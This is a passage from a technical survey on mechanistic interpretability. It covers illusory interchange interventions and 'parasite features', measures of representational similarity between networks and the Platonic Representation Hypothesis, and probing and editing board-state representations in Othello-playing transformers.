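Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. A faithful encoding can include a component that later layers ignore. For example, if a layer stores a state as (y, y) and the next layer reads only the first copy, half of the natural direction for y is disconnected. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

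The objection is right that a disconnected component proves little. The dormant component is more suspicious, because in the illusion it affects the output but changes only because of the swap. In the (y, y) layer, the component that affects the output changes whenever y changes, even without an intervention.

One can check whether an intervention produces unnatural activations by comparing the altered activations with natural ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other. They tested sparse autoencoders, alignment search, and swaps along the difference between two class averages. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

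An intervention can move activations far from their usual values without being misleading. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it occurs only in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. An intervention can also mislead by moving the activations to a value that is common on other inputs.

### How gender can control a verb

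In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's predictions do not change.

Suppose the relevant activations are (gender, number), and the later layers choose a plural verb when the second value is positive. "Man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both take a singular verb. Alignment search might propose the direction at 45 degrees to both axes, v = (1, 1)/√2. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the swap works as follows:

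1. The base's value along v is (−1 − 0.5)/√2 = −1.5/√2.
2. The source's value along v is (1 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.5/√2.
3. The difference is 2/√2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1).
4. Adding this to the base gives (−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The number value is now positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are". With "woman" as the base and "man" as the source, the result is (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Both swaps fit an algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, but the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

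A parasite feature, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues call it, combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike a dormant direction, the steering direction can be one the network regularly uses. In this example, a number value of 0.5 would be normal for a plural subject.

A swap in which both the base and the source are "woman" would expose this example, because the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular, while the algorithm predicts a plural. A parasite feature is harder to notice when the network's answers without a swap already match the algorithm's predictions.

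Parasite features are easier to construct with general linear maps than with rotations, because a linear map can read gender alone and then add a multiple of the difference to number, while a rotation has to read the source and alter the base along the same direction. Suppose the gender values range from −1.2 to −0.8 for men and from 0.8 to 1.2 for women, the map adds λ times the difference, and the verb flips when number rises by more than 0.5. Swapping a woman's value into a man's run raises number by at least 1.6λ, while a swap between two men changes it by at most 0.4λ. Any λ between about 0.31 and 1.25 therefore flips the verb in the first case but not in the second. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the groups are compact and far enough apart in this sense, and they give stricter conditions for rotations.

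They then looked for parasite features in real models, where nobody had added a neuron. Their maps rotated the activations, applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and swapped one of the two resulting values. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number more strongly than rotations alone did. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made a sentence's topic control its sentiment. Swapping between food nouns and entertainment nouns made the target sentiment 37 times as likely, relative to the alternative, even though the adjectives had not changed.

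These algorithms are too strange to mislead anyone, but addition is a more worrying case. A published benchmark had proposed that models use a variable for carrying the one, and Llama gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which requires a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

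Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any other number from 1 to 9, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition would use a carry of 7, for example, so the maps could evidently link the presence of a carry to whatever change in the answer the researchers chose.

Llama might still have a carry variable that it encodes nonlinearly. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the paper defines causal independence only informally. We know from English grammar that gender and verb number are independent, but we have to infer the carry's independence from the experiments.

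### Checks on a successful swap

Restricting the map to rotations is a simple precaution that distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one in the networks with a built-in algorithm. But it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and it did not prevent the illusion in the MLP layer. Testing on new kinds of input exposes maps that have memorised particular names, but it offers little protection against parasite features, since the map for sentiment worked on nouns and adjectives it had not seen before.

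Comparing the network with an untrained copy may also fail to expose a parasite feature, because the feature depends on a direction that steers the output in the right way, and training may have created that direction. A more revealing test uses an algorithm that the network almost certainly doesn't use, such as one that carries a 7. If the map fits that algorithm as well as the plausible one, its success with the plausible one is little evidence that the network uses it. Hewitt and Liang's random labels provide a similar check for probes.

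As a comparison, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole activation vector from the source and measuring how much the output changes, which requires no training. In the example with gender, the swap along v raised number by 1. A swap along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, would lower it by 1. Copying the whole vector does both, so number doesn't change and the verb stays singular. More generally, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, at least approximately when the changes are small. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

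Alignment search often scores higher than copying the whole vector. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, its median score is two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding a direction for making the target output more probable. Just before the output, copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the input. A learned direction there had three times that effect when a small Qwen model judged film reviews. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of changing the input.

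The comparison works for tasks in which the swap should produce the source's own answer. It doesn't work for the carry, because copying everything from 18 + 11 would push the answer towards 29 rather than 81. A modest effect also doesn't show that the map has found the right state. In Geiger and colleagues' BERT experiment, an effect of any size would have been consistent with a representation of either the two words or the relation between them.

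When Sutter, Yao and colleagues erased the two coordinates that their map used for the carry, Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. Llama's addition therefore barely depends on these coordinates, even though changing them is enough to control the answer. This result alone is only moderately strong evidence of a parasite, because Llama may have a second copy of the variable, as in Jiang's example, or otherwise compensate for the loss. This check also can't be used on the algorithm that links gender to verbs, because the model can't perform that task.

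Sutter, Yao and colleagues got the most direct evidence by moving the activations of randomly chosen prompts to different points in the plane of the two coordinates and recording how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. Sums with and without a carry also formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay to either side, in a direction unrelated to the difference between the groups.

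The researchers emphasise that the two directions were at right angles in these plots. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear map can change angles. The better test is whether the inputs lie in the regions that produce their own outputs, because that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This test is hard to apply to larger maps, however. The plots were possible because they involved only two coordinates, whereas the flexible maps for the Pythia models swapped half of a layer's dimensions at once.

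## Comparing the representations of different networks

Most of the tests so far examine a single network. Another kind of evidence comes from comparing separately trained networks. If two networks with different data and architectures arrange their activations in the same way, the similarity probably has a common cause, and the obvious candidate is the world that both datasets describe. However, networks may be similar by one measure but not by another, and any similarity could come from something else they have in common.

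### Measures of similarity

We can't compare two networks neuron by neuron, because neuron 7 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. The usual measures instead run both networks on the same n inputs and compare the relations between those inputs:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists how far apart each pair of inputs is in each network, then correlates the two lists.
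- Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each network's average activation vector and computes the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives two n × n matrices, K and L, and CKA is the cosine between them: ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²).
- Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network, and averages the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common.

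Suppose one network encodes the states of two lamps as the four points (±1, ±1), and another uses the same encoding with the first axis stretched by 3. Both sets of points already have mean zero, so CKA can be computed directly from the dot products between points within each network. Multiplying each dot product in the first network by the matching one in the second and adding the results gives 160. The squared dot products add up to 32 for the first network and 1,312 for the second, so CKA is 160/√(32 × 1,312) ≈ 0.78. But a linear readout can recover the same information from both networks, because dividing its weight on the first axis by 3 undoes the stretch.

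Other measures give different scores for the same pair. The last column is based on the classification by Yao and colleagues. Canonical correlation analysis, in the last row, finds the weighted sums of each network's activations that correlate most strongly with each other.

| Measure | Score | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with squared distances | 0.59 | Rotation, shifts and uniform scaling |
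| Linear CKA | 0.78 | Rotation, shifts and uniform scaling |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | The same, plus any change that keeps the order of distances from each input |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 1 | Any invertible affine map |

The perfect overlap in nearest neighbours is partly luck. If three inputs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 changes the nearest neighbour of the input at the origin from the second input to the third. The perfect canonical correlation is guaranteed because the measure ignores every invertible linear map, but Kornblith and colleagues object to measures with this property.

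CKA can also be too high. Let a, b and c be the states of three independent lamps, again coded as ±1. If one network encodes (3a, b) and another encodes (3a, c), each encodes a lamp that the other doesn't. Their CKA is still 81/82, or about 0.99, because CKA depends mostly on whatever varies most, which here is 3a.

### One function, many representations

Networks with identical predictions can still have a low CKA, since their last hidden layers need to match only up to a linear map. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the ways the hidden representation W₁x of a two-layer linear network W₂W₁x can vary without changing the network's output. The hidden layer can be transformed by any invertible linear map that the readout undoes, and it can also carry parts of the input that don't matter to the task, as long as the readout cancels them.

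Braun and colleagues found weights that perfectly solved a task of placing items in a hierarchy while the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. They also altered a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits so that its activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels for the training set.

Similar representations don't imply similar functions, because the weights in later layers can differ. When Braun and colleagues used one network's hidden layer to predict another's, the fit depended mainly on how constrained the two representations were, and less on whether the networks computed the same function.

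Ordinary training doesn't produce hidden representations shaped like elephants, so something must restrict the hidden layer. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise can be the reason, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁. Noise in the weights, however, affects each layer separately. Suppose the networks with the square and the stretched square both have to output the states of both lamps, and we add a little noise of equal variance to every weight. The extra error is then proportional to the average squared length of the hidden vectors plus the sum of the squared readout weights. This is 2 + 2 = 4 for the square and 10 + 1.1 = 11.1 for the stretched square, so the stretched network is almost three times as sensitive to weight noise.

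Braun and colleagues proved that the training data determine the matrix of dot products between hidden representations in two-layer linear networks that best resist weight noise, so all such networks have the same matrix. The representations themselves can still differ by a rotation. In their ReLU networks, most changes that added redundant or rescaled neurons made performance more sensitive to weight noise.

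Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can have a similar effect. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders on separate samples. Without any such restriction, none of the 48 pairs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any sample size they tried. With weight decay, which makes training favour one of the many equivalent solutions, the pairs agreed reliably once there were 4,096 examples.

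The theory was less successful outside linear networks. Shi and colleagues predicted that pairs of small image classifiers trained without weight decay would not reliably share nearest neighbours, but all 96 pairs shared them when trained on 250,000 images.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known version of the argument from convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

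Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that the models that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also gave 1,024 captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to image models, then measured how much each caption's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its picture. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the image models. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

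They suggest several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and deep networks tend to prefer simple solutions. None of these reasons mentions the world directly. To connect the shared representation to the world, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised one made of discrete events. Every sensor is a bijection, so each event produces its own observation and no two events look the same. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two representations approaches, up to a constant,

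log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))],

which is called pointwise mutual information. If rain and thunder occur together four times as often as they would by chance, this is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A bijective sensor only renames the events, so the number is the same for a network that sees pictures and one that reads words.

This amounts to an identifiability theorem. The dot products fix the representations up to a rotation and a shift, so in this world every such network would learn the same geometry. However, the geometry reflects only how often events occur together. We would have to infer where the events are, or what causes them, from those frequencies.

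The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that sensors are bijective. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which accepts that representations align across kinds of data but considers the Platonic reading unmotivated, points out that the statistics are identical because of this assumption. Huh and colleagues concede that it fails for real images and text, since a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a description can't fully convey a solar eclipse. They found that longer, more detailed captions aligned better with images, as one would expect if lost information were part of the problem.

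### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how similar two networks would look if their representations were unrelated. With randomly paired inputs, the average CKA is √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the representations occupy. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.05 if d₁ and d₂ are both 50, and 0.29 if both are 300. Wider networks can therefore have a higher CKA even when their representations are unrelated. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and the same 1,024 inputs.

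Pairs of deeper networks are also more likely to get a high similarity score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer networks allow 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer.
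2. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which inputs were close together but not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

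Shi and colleagues object that the calibration can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, even if the real score comes from a different pair. Suppose two small networks have a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones have 0.40 and 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the order reverses. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.

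This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically convincing trend. The results also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing networks. With clipping, CKA and neighbour overlap at the middle layer both rose with size in the BLOOMZ family, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. With ordinary normalisation alone, both fell with size, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. Because the direction of the trend depends on clipping, it is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

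### How fine is the agreement?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs is about 1% of the collection, which isn't very local. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images, and the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more images to choose from, an image model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with others about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the link between language ability and alignment levels off in more recent models.

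A rough calculation suggests that the shared structure isn't quite as coarse as this sounds. If two networks sorted the inputs into the same equal-sized groups and matched only by chance within each group, an overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 inputs would require about 14 groups, and an overlap of 0.008 among 15 million would require about 12,000. Both overlaps are still far below 1, the value for networks with the same representation.

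You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that convergence is not only local. They connected each network's inputs by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs. The share of links common to two networks rose with model size, even after calibration. The trend weakened when they gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed between the networks.

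However, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that image and language models shared. The tree result therefore mostly repeats the neighbour result, and it is unclear whether agreement on the other links grows with size.

### Comparing algorithms

These measures all compare geometry, but we might care more about whether two networks solve a task in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test this without first working out what either network does. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare whole sets of implementations because one network can fit several algorithms.

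In practice, they sample the implementations. For each of the two networks, they start with the circuit that performs the task and alter components outside it to produce variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network, where "close" means that a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other with little error. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score, called congruity, is 0. If this happens only half the time, the comparison doesn't distinguish the networks, and the score is 1.

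Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two relied on counting. For each algorithm they built 100 transformers, all of which were right at least 96% of the time. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity therefore separated groups that accuracy alone could not have separated.

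They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on working out who received a gift. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. This result is harder to interpret, because models in the same family also have similar architectures and training, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed.

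A high score is also ambiguous because it means only that the comparison found no difference. If the variants are very unlike the original, the other network will often look just as close, whatever algorithm it uses. Sun and Toneva's bounds are accordingly weaker when an interpretation's implementations vary widely. The comparison also still depends partly on geometry, because it uses linear maps between activations. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that two networks use the same algorithm, not which states of the world the algorithm's variables stand for.

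### Common causes other than the world

Shared inputs can make two networks look alike even if neither has learned anything. A wide linear layer with random weights roughly preserves the dot products between its inputs, apart from their overall scale. Two such layers with different random weights will have a CKA close to 1 on the same inputs. Shuffling the inputs doesn't reveal the problem, because it destroys the similarity and makes the original score look significant. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help, as it does with probes.

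Pixels and letters share no such geometry, so agreement between image models and language models is better evidence that the networks have learned something. But the agreement still depends on the inputs chosen for the comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align. Koepke and colleagues found lower agreement when an image could match several captions or a caption several images, as is normal outside curated collections.

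The training data can also be a common cause of convergence. People often choose what to photograph and what to write about for the same reasons. Newspapers, for example, print more stories and pictures per plane crash than per car crash. An image model and a language model trained on newspapers could therefore converge on similar but wrong estimates of how common each kind of crash is, because both would reflect how often newspapers report crashes.

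Networks also share learning biases. Most researchers train networks by similar methods, and the autoencoder experiment shows that the training method can determine whether two networks agree at all. If training tends to give more variance to features that are simple or easy to learn, CKA will be high whenever networks share those features, as with the lamps encoded as (3a, b) and (3a, c). Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that researchers prefer human-like systems and designs that suit existing hardware.

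Agreement between networks can still be informative even if they are biased towards certain solutions. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, resistance to weight noise selects one similarity matrix, but the training data determine its contents. To test whether agreement comes from the world, researchers can vary the other suspected causes one at a time and see whether the agreement persists. Shi and colleagues did this for the training objective in a simplified model. Two learners with different objectives eventually agreed on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves, the pattern Gröger and colleagues reported. Their result doesn't seem to explain the real models, though. Allowing for a distortion that preserves the order of distances accounted for only about 0.1% more of the mismatch between image and language models than a straight-line fit did.

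Even if the world is the common cause, similarity scores don't show which state of the world each network represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. The imagined brain region that responds to both faces and sockets is an example. A second system with the same responses would get a high similarity score whether the two represent "face" or "face or socket". Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the network does with the internal state, and at how that contributes to success or failure on a task.

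## Claims about small worlds whose states are known: board games and hidden Markov processes

In small worlds such as board games and simulated random processes, researchers know the rules and can calculate the true state after every step, so they can check claims about a network's representation against that state. This is rarely possible for networks trained on photographs or news articles. Othello is the best-known of these small worlds.

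Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on each square.

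### Finding a board in a list of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. Each move was a token such as "D3", standing for one of the 60 squares outside the centre, and the network received no information about how the squares are arranged. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one.

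Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction on unfamiliar games was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so the network had not simply memorised lists of moves.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the seventh layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
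|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe could in principle compute the board from the moves itself. The probe's results on the untrained network make this unlikely. That network's activations also carry information about the moves, but the same kind of probe got 26.2% of squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board and that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way".

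### Mine and yours

The nonlinearity depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with at most 75.0% with black and white.

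The reason is the same as in the two-lamp example. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, up to labelling. If a layer encodes ownership and turn along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover colour, but a small nonlinear probe can. Averaged over a game, about 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73%. The linear black/white probe did little better than that.

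The relative labels also suit the task, because labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" makes the test for a legal move the same for both players. The network therefore needs only one set of rules. Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Whether an encoding is linear therefore depends on which variable we say it encodes.

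### How much of the board is due to flips?

Even an accuracy of 99% needs to be compared with a baseline. Garg calculated how well one can predict the board without simulating any flips. Knowing only the move number and which square is being predicted gives an accuracy of 0.62, and adding the last four moves raises it to 0.66. Adding who placed each disc and how long ago raises it to about 0.80. The moves determine the board exactly, so an accuracy of 1 is possible, and the gap between 0.80 and 1 is due entirely to flips.

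| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.745 | −0.30 |
| Black/white/empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours/empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe is no more accurate than a baseline that uses only disc placement. The linear mine/yours probe closes nearly all of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, which is strong evidence that the network has computed the effects of flips.

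The 45% in the middle row probably understates what a nonlinear probe can do, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' probe, trained on more data, was correct about 98.3% of the time, which would be roughly 91% of the headroom if the same floor applied to their test games. A probe could recover the information under either set of labels, but it needs fewer examples to learn the linear rule.

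The network had little to compute for empty squares, because a square is occupied if its token has appeared, and a linear readout of the moves can determine this. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy a signal for each past move to later positions. This signal points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. Immediately after that attention step, a probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Whether a square is empty is therefore decodable but not computed in the sense used here, whereas ownership is both.

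### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing its activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe predicted a different owner for one square. They edited five successive layers because later layers draw on unedited activations from earlier moves and can undo a single edit. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.

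They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for instance, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it omitted. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not merely recalling positions from its training.

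Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding one fixed vector per square and label at every layer. The errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed the owner of a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc.

These edits are more convincing than many successful swaps. The probes were trained on the board rather than the network's output, so their training, unlike that of parasite features, didn't reward a direction for steering the output. The prediction was also specific. Giving C4 to the current player might make E4 legal in one game and F7 in another, depending on the discs between them. A fixed vector can have both effects only if later layers combine it with information about other squares.

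The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for this reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 97%. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's errors, measured against the board without that flip, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. An eight-layer transformer doesn't have enough layers to apply such flips one move at a time through a 60-move game, so it must work out much of the board in parallel.

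### How precisely do edits fix the encoding?

A successful edit only loosely constrains the direction. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. One variant deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them and lets players move next to any of their own discs. The probe directions for this variant and for standard Othello had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, which corresponds to an angle of 48 degrees. Yet editing the variant's boards with the standard Othello directions worked almost as well as using the variant's own.

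Chawla and colleagues conclude that the two games share a board representation, which is plausible. But the result also shows that an edit can work even when its direction is some way from the best one. The direction only needs a large enough component along those that later layers use, provided the rest of it does little harm. The edits therefore support the claim that the network uses ownership, but they do not establish exactly which direction encodes it.

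In another experiment, one network learned both standard Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with a cosine of 0.03, but the best rotation raised the cosine to 0.98. This score is less impressive than it looks, because rotations in 512 dimensions are so flexible that even random sets of directions reached 0.68.

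A stronger test used one rotation for the whole network, fitted to activations from all layers. Chawla and colleagues ran new standard games through the network, rotated the activations partway through, and checked the predictions against the scrambled names. The predictions were nearly perfect at every layer where they applied the rotation, except the last. The network evidently encoded both games the same way, up to a rotation. This doesn't show that it uses any of the same mechanisms for both, since separate mechanisms for the same problem could also have matching geometry.

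Chawla and colleagues also studied a variant of Othello in which only the outermost trapped discs flip. Many opening sequences are legal in both this variant and standard Othello but lead to different boards. The fourth layer's MLP produced a signal on the squares where the two boards differed and almost none elsewhere.

Before steering, moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of the probability that the network assigned to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction. The network therefore has a component that influences which game's rules it applies, in addition to its encoding of the board.

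### Does the board have an internal structure?

A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions share a simpler structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label, and turns the activations into a matrix B. The score for label c on square s is

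r_sᵀ B f_c.

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, the structured probe reached 99% accuracy using about 57,000 parameters, while the linear probes used 98,000. A standard low-rank approximation of the linear probes, with about as many parameters as the structured probe, reached only 85%. This comparison somewhat favours the structured probe, because its directions can span up to 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions, while the approximation had 80. With 120 dimensions, the approximation also reached 99%.

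The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60% of their nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares. Row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors, compared with 24% for a probe trained on artificial activations that gave every square and label a random vector.

However, the scores don't determine these cosines, because multiplying every square vector by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in B leaves the scores the same, as with queries and keys. The comparison with random codes suggests that the network's activations influenced the geometry the probe learned, but the particular angles also depend on how the probe was trained.

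Edits based on the structured probe worked almost perfectly, even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. Edits based on ordinary linear probes did too, so the result doesn't show that the network itself separates squares from labels. Lee and colleagues say they don't claim that it does.

### Agreement between Othello networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and used linear maps to align the models' last hidden layers. The average cosine similarity between aligned activations ranged from 0.69 to 0.97 across pairs of models. They present this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

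The evidence from alignment between models seems weaker to me. The aligned models were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so whatever they shared was not an accurate representation of legal moves. The alignment could reflect simpler features, such as the latest move or how far the game had progressed. The choice of layer doesn't help either, because networks that make the same predictions must have linearly related last hidden layers whether or not they track a board. Supporting the hypothesis would require showing that the alignment extends to which player owns a disc after several flips.

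### A board or a bag of heuristics?

A probe can find the board state in a network without showing how the network computes it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". In that post, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues described neurons that act like local rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is correct if the move trapped discs along that row. But the move could have been legal because of a diagonal, in which case B4 might still belong to the other player.

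Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicted the neuron's activation from the true state of the board, the latest move and the latest flips. In the fifth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees left most predictions intact, while removing those neurons sharply reduced accuracy.

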